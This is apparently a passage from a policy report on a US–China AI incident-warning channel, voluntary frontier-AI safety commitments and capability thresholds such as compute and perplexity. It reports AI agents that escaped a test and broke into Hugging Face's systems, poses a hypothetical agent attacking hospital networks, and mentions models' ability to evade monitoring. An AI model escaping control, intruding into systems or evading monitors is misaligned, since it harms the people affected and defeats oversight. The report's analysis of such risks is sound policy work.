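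The two governments have also described different agendas. Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, stressed working together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

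### The November talks

By 24 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had met again or that the channel was working.

Earlier in the month, Bessent told an American audience that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no separate date for the talks and no public information on who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue or the channel. On 24 November,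 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?").

Officials may have met quietly, or in the last days of the month. But the details of the channel depended heavily on this round. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") that people involved on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September and the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Without those details, the two countries have agreed to have a channel but not on when to use it.

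### What earlier channels achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone", was a teleprinter link. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators at both ends exchanged test messages around the clock to make sure the line worked.

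The hotline's first major use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. The hotline did not slow the arms race, but it let Washington explain the flights before Soviet commanders could mistake them for an intervention in the war.

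Governments wrote the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, before Moscow had admitted anything. Under the convention, a state must give notice "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must first report what happened, when and where, and then send the data neighbours need to protect people. Each state also names a contact point available at all hours. China and the United States are both parties.

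The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it has helped most when a government was willing to communicate. Japan began sending information to the International Atomic Energy Agency on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium in autumn 2017, no country gave notice of an accident. Russia denied responsibility, although the measurements pointed to the southern Urals.

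An AI version would be even harder to enforce. Radiation drifts across borders and can be traced to its source, so a state that hides a large accident will often be caught. An AI agent can act through rented servers in a third country, which makes it harder to trace. In July 2026, Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems but could not tell which model was behind it. A duty to give notice of AI incidents would therefore depend more on each government's honesty than the nuclear duty does.

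### When to call, and who answers

The most detailed public proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a narrow, voluntary channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the procedures for urgent notices and review incidents afterwards. Yuyuan Tantian's list for the November talks includes much of the same content but calls for firmer obligations.

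| Question | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | The dialogue would develop shared definitions | Loss of control and escapes, once both sides agree on what counts as a major risk |
| Who takes part? | Civilian agencies, with technical experts | A coordinating group, with civilian, military and industry subgroups | Not specified |
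| What do they disclose? | Technical facts, but no intelligence and no accusations | Information on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Both sides would agree on a list |
| How fast? | Faster than existing lines | The dialogue would set procedures | Both sides would agree on a deadline |
| What follows? | No enforceable commitments | Consultation and review | Constraints on a side that fails to notify |

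Elmgren and Koh's trigger leaves out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. It would probably also have left out the July break-in at Hugging Face, which endangered nobody's life and needed no large-scale response. A narrow trigger may be right for an emergency line, since frequent alerts about minor events would teach both governments to ignore it. But a low-damage incident can still be dangerous if it looks like an attack. A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 required immediate notice of "unexplained" incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could likewise cover any event that the other government might reasonably mistake for a hostile act, even if the damage is small.

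Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department staff the American side, supported by CAISI, the American testing institute, which already deals with frontier developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. So far, Bessent's Treasury has led for the Americans. The Treasury has influence with the president, but urgent notices should go to someone who can interpret a server log and knows whom to call at each developer.

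Yuyuan Tantian also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who thinks California could build trust first while the federal government moves slowly. California already collects incident reports, so it could perhaps help define what counts as an incident, but it could not reassure Beijing that the American military was uninvolved in one.

Some existing arrangements are too slow for AI incidents. The Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. The first notice of an AI incident should take an hour or two, which is realistic only if it can be incomplete. The nuclear convention is a good model because under it states report the basic facts at once and explain them later. For AI, the basic facts would be when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it was continuing and what the other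 side should check.

The proposals differ most on what should happen when a government fails to give notice. A penalty would be difficult to apply, because the other side would have to show that the government knew about the incident, and it might discourage late reports, which are still useful. A joint review after each serious incident seems more practical, and a government that had kept quiet would at least have to answer questions.

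### An unknown agent in a hospital network

Suppose that laboratory and patient-record systems fail at thirty hospitals in one Chinese province. Technicians find an AI agent moving through the network from rented servers in the United States. The agent could have escaped from an American company's test, criminals could be running a stolen or downloaded model, or an American agency could have ordered the attack.

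The Chinese contact point sends a short written notice with the time, the server addresses and a request for help. The American contact point confirms receipt, then asks the company that owns the servers to cut them off and asks each frontier developer whether the agent is theirs. The developers may not know. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. An honest first answer from Washington might be that the United States has not ordered an attack, does not know whose agent this is and will report again in two hours.

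Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other mechanisms. That is sensible when the hostility is clear, but on Friday night nobody in Beijing could know whether the incident was a hostile act. The effects of an incident and the uncertainty about its cause therefore have to be enough to justify a call.

How much Washington's reply reassures Beijing depends on what it says. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that the American government ordered the attack, and make the following guesses about how it would reply if it had and if it hadn't.

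| Washington's reply | Chance if it is innocent | Chance if it ordered the attack | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial with evidence that China can check | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| A bare denial | 45% | 75% | 29% |
| No reply | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how well each explanation predicts the evidence. For silence, the calculation is (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.08, or 50%.

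With these numbers, a bare denial makes Chinese officials slightly more suspicious, because an innocent government could often have offered evidence as well. Evidence that they can check almost removes the suspicion. The best evidence would probably be visible in the hospitals, if the agent stopped when the Americans said they had shut it down. In the first hour, though, even an innocent government would rarely have any evidence to send, so Chinese officials should read little into a bare denial that early.

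A warning channel works better if developers must report incidents to their own governments quickly. Elmgren and Koh concede that such reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. They seem right, since a contact list and a message template take very little work to prepare, and a government with poor information can still say that it is investigating.

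### Can a rival ignore or abuse the channel?

China has left American calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered before. Elmgren and Koh cite calls made after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. In both cases China was the injured party and the Americans were trying to explain themselves. An AI channel could fail in the same way if an American company's AI agent harmed people in China and Washington wanted to say that it was an accident.

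Elmgren and Koh propose putting the line in civilian agencies and using it routinely, so that answering a message is normal work rather than a political gesture. This should help, but the line may still not survive a crisis. China cancelled meetings under Godek and Elmgren's own model, the two navies' regular talks on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A written system would help a little more, because a technician in Beijing could read a message and check the servers even while the country's leaders refused to take a call.

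A government can also lie over a warning channel. When President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Carter had other sources, so the lie did not fool him, and he publicly called the reply false. Governments should likewise treat an AI notice as a claim to check. Asking for technical facts, such as server logs, makes checking easier. A state that sends false logs risks having a later, truthful warning ignored.

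The worry about exposing weaknesses is harder to dismiss. A notice about the hospitals would reveal that their defences had failed, and one about an escaped agent might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Former American officials gave Beijing a reason to worry when they argued that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A government could report which servers attacked it without describing the flaw they used. The extra exposure would often be small because the hospitals' attackers already know about the flaw, though it would be larger for a developer reporting an escape that nobody else had noticed.

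Some Chinese objections concern the wider relationship. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper, supports the dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on safety incidents but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessment or compliance frameworks that Washington had defined alone. The Americans fear that China will demand concessions for taking part. A narrow channel avoids much of this, because neither side would have to change its export rules or adopt the other's tests. Both sides also have a reason to want the channel, since the failing hospitals could be in either country.

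Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the obvious next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Agreeing on such requirements would demand much more of both governments, since they could run a warning channel without changing any rules for their own companies.

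## Joint commitments: what companies and governments have promised and whether they keep it

Companies and governments have made many promises about how developers should handle powerful systems. Most are voluntary, so their value depends on whether anyone would notice a breach and whether the signatory would face consequences for it.

### Four tests of a promise

A promise is easier to rely on if it passes four tests:

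- It is specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether the signatory had kept it.
- Outsiders can observe compliance.
- A date applies, so a signatory can't answer "not yet" forever.
- Something follows from a breach, such as a fine or a lost contract.

A company's promise to "prioritise safety" meets none of these four criteria. A promise to publish the results of its cyberattack tests by 1 March meets three, and would meet the fourth if customers could cancel their contracts when the results were late. A promise can meet all four and still require very little of the company.

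A company's incentive to keep a promise depends on both the chance that a breach is discovered and the loss that would follow. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, but would lose $100 million in business if customers found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company would profit on average by skipping the test. If it had also promised to publish the results, customers would notice a missing report, and the chance of discovery might rise to 60%. The expected loss would then be $60 million, more than the $50 million gain. Adding a $60 million fine while leaving the chance of discovery at 20% would raise the expected loss to only $32 million, so in this example requiring publication deters the company more than the fine does.

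### Seven sets of promises

The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven broad actions, such as testing models before release and investing in security. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks the company considers intolerable and what it will do as a model approaches them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

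The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and also requires a framework, along with a report on each model before release.

The Call for Control of September 2026 is more a request than a promise. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". A company can't make a test legally mandatory for itself, and the leaders do not ask governments to require one by law. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN members to explore creating an international institution.

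The White House accord is officially called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and give oversight staff enough power to do their jobs. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

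The Paris declaration came in November, and the Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. They are meant to guide choices, and Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that they do not prescribe a regulatory system. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they call for people to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

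| Commitment | Specific? | Can outsiders observe compliance? | Does a date apply? | Does anything follow from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) with OECD reporting | Barely; eleven broad actions | Partly; companies publish unaudited answers | No | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Partly; each company sets its own thresholds | They can see whether a framework exists, but rarely whether the company follows it | February 2025 for the framework | No |
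| EU code of practice (2025) | Yes | The AI Office can; the public sees much less | Yes; the legal duties began in August 2025 | Yes, if the company also fails its duties under the AI Act |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Barely; it mostly asks others to act | Partly | No | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Partly | They can see a published roadmap; the auditor reports to the company's board | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nothing announced |
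| Paris declaration (November 2026) | In parts | They could see a public repository and published findings | No | No |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No | No | No | No |

The dates improve the White House accord, but their order is odd. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Companies are therefore due to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards to audit. There is no deadline for completing the audit, so the board committee could hold its first review without any findings from outside the company.

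Reporters also disagree about how firm the dates are. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the dates "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate.

It isn't clear who has accepted the Dumfries principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which facilitated the talks, describes participants from these companies only as contributors. One principle is that developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". A customer who thought a model fell short of this would have trouble holding a company to a principle it may not have signed.

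### The Paris declaration, clause by clause

The full text from the Government of the Netherlands mixes firm promises with very loose ones, sometimes in the same sentence.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but they do not appoint anyone to write it. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. They "recognize the role" that NAAIMES can play in making results comparable, but give the network no task or budget.

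They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This will be one of the easier promises to check, since anyone can see whether the repository exists. However, the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive, so a developer could withhold the result that a foreign government most needs. Some results should stay private, such as a working method for making a pathogen. A sensible rule would be to disclose that a test took place and whether the model passed, even when the details stay secret.

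The strongest language concerns "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. The signatories also call for independent third-party evaluation. But the compliance promise depends on each country's rules, so a developer in a country without frontier standards has none to comply with.

The developers' own commitments also include independent evaluation, but in a much weaker form. Developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could cite the last phrase to justify continuing to do so.

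The shutdown clause is better because it covers models that nobody has put on sale, which the EU's reporting duty may not. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". The clause would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but it might not have stopped them, because OpenAI could already shut down its tests and chose to restart them. A shutdown mechanism also needs a rule for when to use it, and the signatories did not agree on one.

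On internal governance, developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which a company could satisfy without ever completing one.

The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. But on specifics, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The scope is usefully broad, since it covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses that most incident-reporting laws leave out.

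Governments' clearest promise is to offer secure, confidential whistleblowing channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The EU's AI Office opened such a channel in November 2025, so the three signatories that are EU members already have one to build on. Even if a channel hides an employee's name, their employer could guess it and fire them, so some signatory countries will probably need to use employment law to keep the promise in full.

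Governments also recognise that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They stress that this clarity would help companies as well as victims, but they do not promise any particular liability rule.

### Who signed, and the complaint that it lacks teeth

The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it is an official text from a signatory, but whether Sakana signed remains uncertain. President Macron's office published the document as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government calls it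 a declaration.

Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone. About 50 people took part, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed in Paris but is not among the six signatories of the White House accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

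The states do not overlap much either. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Britain, France and Japan were missing from the Call for Control in September. All three are on the Dutch list for Paris. But of the twenty countries whose leaders originally signed the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on the Dutch list. The missing signatories include Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. They may not have been at the meeting, which had 50 people, so their absence is weak evidence that they disagreed. Still, it means a developer reading the two texts could not tell which governments expect what.

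CeSIA, a French AI safety nonprofit, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 campaign for international "red lines", things that no AI system should be allowed to do. The criticism is accurate, since no clause sets a level of danger at which a signatory must stop, and a signatory that ignores the text faces no penalty.

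Neither Macron nor the companies seem to have answered CeSIA directly. Their best defence is probably that limits need measurements. If two institutes can't agree on a model's score, a limit based on that score will be disputed whenever a model comes close to it, and the common framework could reduce such disputes. That defence would be much stronger if the framework had an author and a deadline. Some limits on conduct also don't need a score. For instance, the signatories could have agreed that if a developer's agents escape during a test, the developer won't resume it until someone outside the company has reviewed the cause.

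### Have companies kept earlier promises?

The most direct evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

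A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it. It is reasonable to keep the details of a defence secret, but naming an outside firm that had checked a company's security would not help a thief. Outsiders could not tell the secure companies from the careless ones, so the promise failed even where the weights were safe.

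Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, another French nonprofit, graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored only 52%.

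That is a demanding standard for documents that companies had been writing for only a year or two, and SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management. The gap between 35% and 52% is more informative than the low scores, because a company could close it by doing what its competitors already did. However, the study graded what companies wrote, and a company could still ignore an excellent framework.

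In 2025, two companies appeared to fall short of their commitments. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August. It faced criticism but no other consequences. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither side was clearly right, because the commitments include public transparency but don't specify how soon after a release it is due, or whether an "experimental" release counts.

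Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by revising it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It set conditions for doing so, including publicly acknowledging the change. The argument for this is sensible, because a careful developer that stops alone may only lose the market to a careless one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can cause all the others to loosen their safeguards. That is a good reason to make promises jointly and make them hard to leave.

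In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight companies on 35 indicators of their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index covers safety practices in general, not just whether companies keep their commitments. The institute is an advocacy group, though outside experts assign the grades.

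All of these results predate the promises made in autumn 2026. The first of those promises with a deadline are due on 31 December, when anyone will be able to count how many of the six companies have named an auditor.

### How a promise becomes a duty

After the Paris summit of February 2025, an opinion article in the Deccan Herald argued that governments should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. The EU had already begun to introduce such requirements. The article quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration".

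The EU set a legal duty first and worked out the detailed promises afterwards. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the method unspecified. The AI Office therefore invited companies, academics and campaigners to help independent experts draft a code. The experts adopted the safety framework, the central idea of the Seoul commitments, and added requirements that make it easier to check. Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office its framework, send it a report before placing a model on the market, and use outside evaluators unless it qualifies for an exception.

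On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the member states confirmed that the code was an adequate way to meet the Act's duties. The duties applied from the next day, and the Commission's power to fine companies began a year later. A company that breaks the code loses its easiest way to prove that it obeys the law, but it is not fined for the breach itself. The Commission can then ask for documents and run its own evaluation of the model, and if the company has failed its legal duties, it can fine the company or restrict the model. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

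Companies can still refuse to sign the code or sign only part of it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must find their own way to show that they comply with the Act in the areas covered by what they did not sign. If Meta abandoned the framework it wrote after Seoul, it would risk only its reputation under the Seoul commitments, but in Europe it would need a replacement.

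California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Making a company's own commitments legally binding is quick and spares legislators from writing technical rules that soon go out of date. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises less has less to violate. The EU code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

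Buyers can also make a promise binding by writing it into their contracts. The American standards agency wrote guidance on how contractors should protect sensitive government data, and the Pentagon required its contractors to follow it. The Justice Department has since pursued contractors that falsely claimed to comply. A health ministry could likewise buy only from developers whose outside auditor has reported, and could cancel the contract if the audits stopped. This works across borders without a treaty, since a government can set terms for a foreign supplier. It works best for large buyers, which a developer can't easily do without.

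Promises can also become legally enforceable once other people rely on them. A company that sells shares can face claims if it misleads investors about its safety practices, and Duball reports that Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a public offering. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long done so against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It could perhaps treat a false claim about a safety audit in the same way. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

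### When a promise displaces law

A voluntary promise can also take the place of a law that legislators might otherwise have passed. This is most likely when politicians offer the promise as a reason not to legislate and set no date for reconsidering. A government could also use the promise to justify removing existing duties.

The White House accord has some of these features. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws. If it tried again and cited the accord as a substitute, a promise to hire an auditor whose findings the public may never see could replace developers' legal duty in California to follow their frameworks.

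Supporters can reasonably answer that companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its first proposal into the AI Act. A promise can also test an idea, such as external audits, before legislators settle the details. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

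The chemical industry's experience supports Pascal. American chemical companies set up Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but for years the programme had no outside checks or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. Poor performers may have joined to improve their reputations. The accord has the same weakness as Responsible Care, though the same result isn't certain because frontier AI has far fewer companies and much closer public attention.

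Whether the accord leads to law may become clearer in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. LaCasse reports that companies and others have begun pitching proposals, including a seven-point framework from Bill Gates that includes a standalone AI regulator. The six signatories may find a law more attractive once they have hired their auditors, because they will already have paid much of the cost and a law would impose it on competitors that promised nothing. They would also have reason to want a law that requires no more than the accord does, with an auditor who reports only to the board and no deadline for completing the audit.

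## Agreed limits and verification: how states could check one another

None of the joint promises of 2026 sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop. An agreed limit would set one, and it needs a measure, a level on that measure, a stated consequence and a way for each side to check the other. For example, the United States and China could agree that if any model takes over a simulated power grid in more than half of its attempts, its developer must tell both governments within a week and train nothing stronger until outside testers have confirmed its safeguards. "More than half" is the capability threshold, the level at which the consequence takes effect.

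Some developers' safety frameworks already contain thresholds of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a foreign government usually can't check the result.

### Compute, tests or text prediction

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard design, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in New York's law. A developer knows this figure before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it by counting chips.

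However, compute is a poor guide to how capable a model will be. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. Better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, an effect that Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* helps to estimate. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. A limit at 10²⁶ would have missed these models, some of which advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of powerful internal models").

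Test results measure danger more directly, but a test stops being useful as models approach its highest possible score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. A treaty limit of 95% on MMLU would never have taken effect, however capable models became. Evaluators at METR find the abilities that matter for AI research increasingly hard to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Tests also give late warning, because by the time one shows that a model has crossed a limit, the model is already on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it.

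On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers take it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, when rewards teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

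OpenAI's scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and the company's most recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from e^(−0.99) ≈ 37% to e^(−0.8) ≈ 45%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68–0.70, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

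These scores are hard to compare across companies because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's system splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other's splits it into 160, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and the second model seems to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. The LessWrong writer Davidmanheim thinks that, for this reason, comparing per-token losses directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Scoring both models per character on the same hidden text would remove most of the problem.

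Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives the details:

- Perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
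- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

These are good objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both men work for competitors that a given limit would affect differently, which is a reason to have someone else set the limits. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wasn't sure that perplexity was the right metric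 but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

| Measure | When it is known | What it misses | What a checker has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods that get more from each operation | The chips, and how long they ran |
| Perplexity | During and after pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | The raw pretrained model, run on an agreed text |
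| Test results | After training | Abilities that testers didn't look for or couldn't bring out | The finished model, with its safeguards removed |

An agreement could use compute to determine who has to give notice, perplexity to forecast which models need a closer look, and tests to determine whether the limit applies. If crossing any one of the three thresholds led to a consultation, a company would gain little by gaming a single number. The two governments would also hold some unnecessary meetings, which seems tolerable.

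### The proposals of 2026

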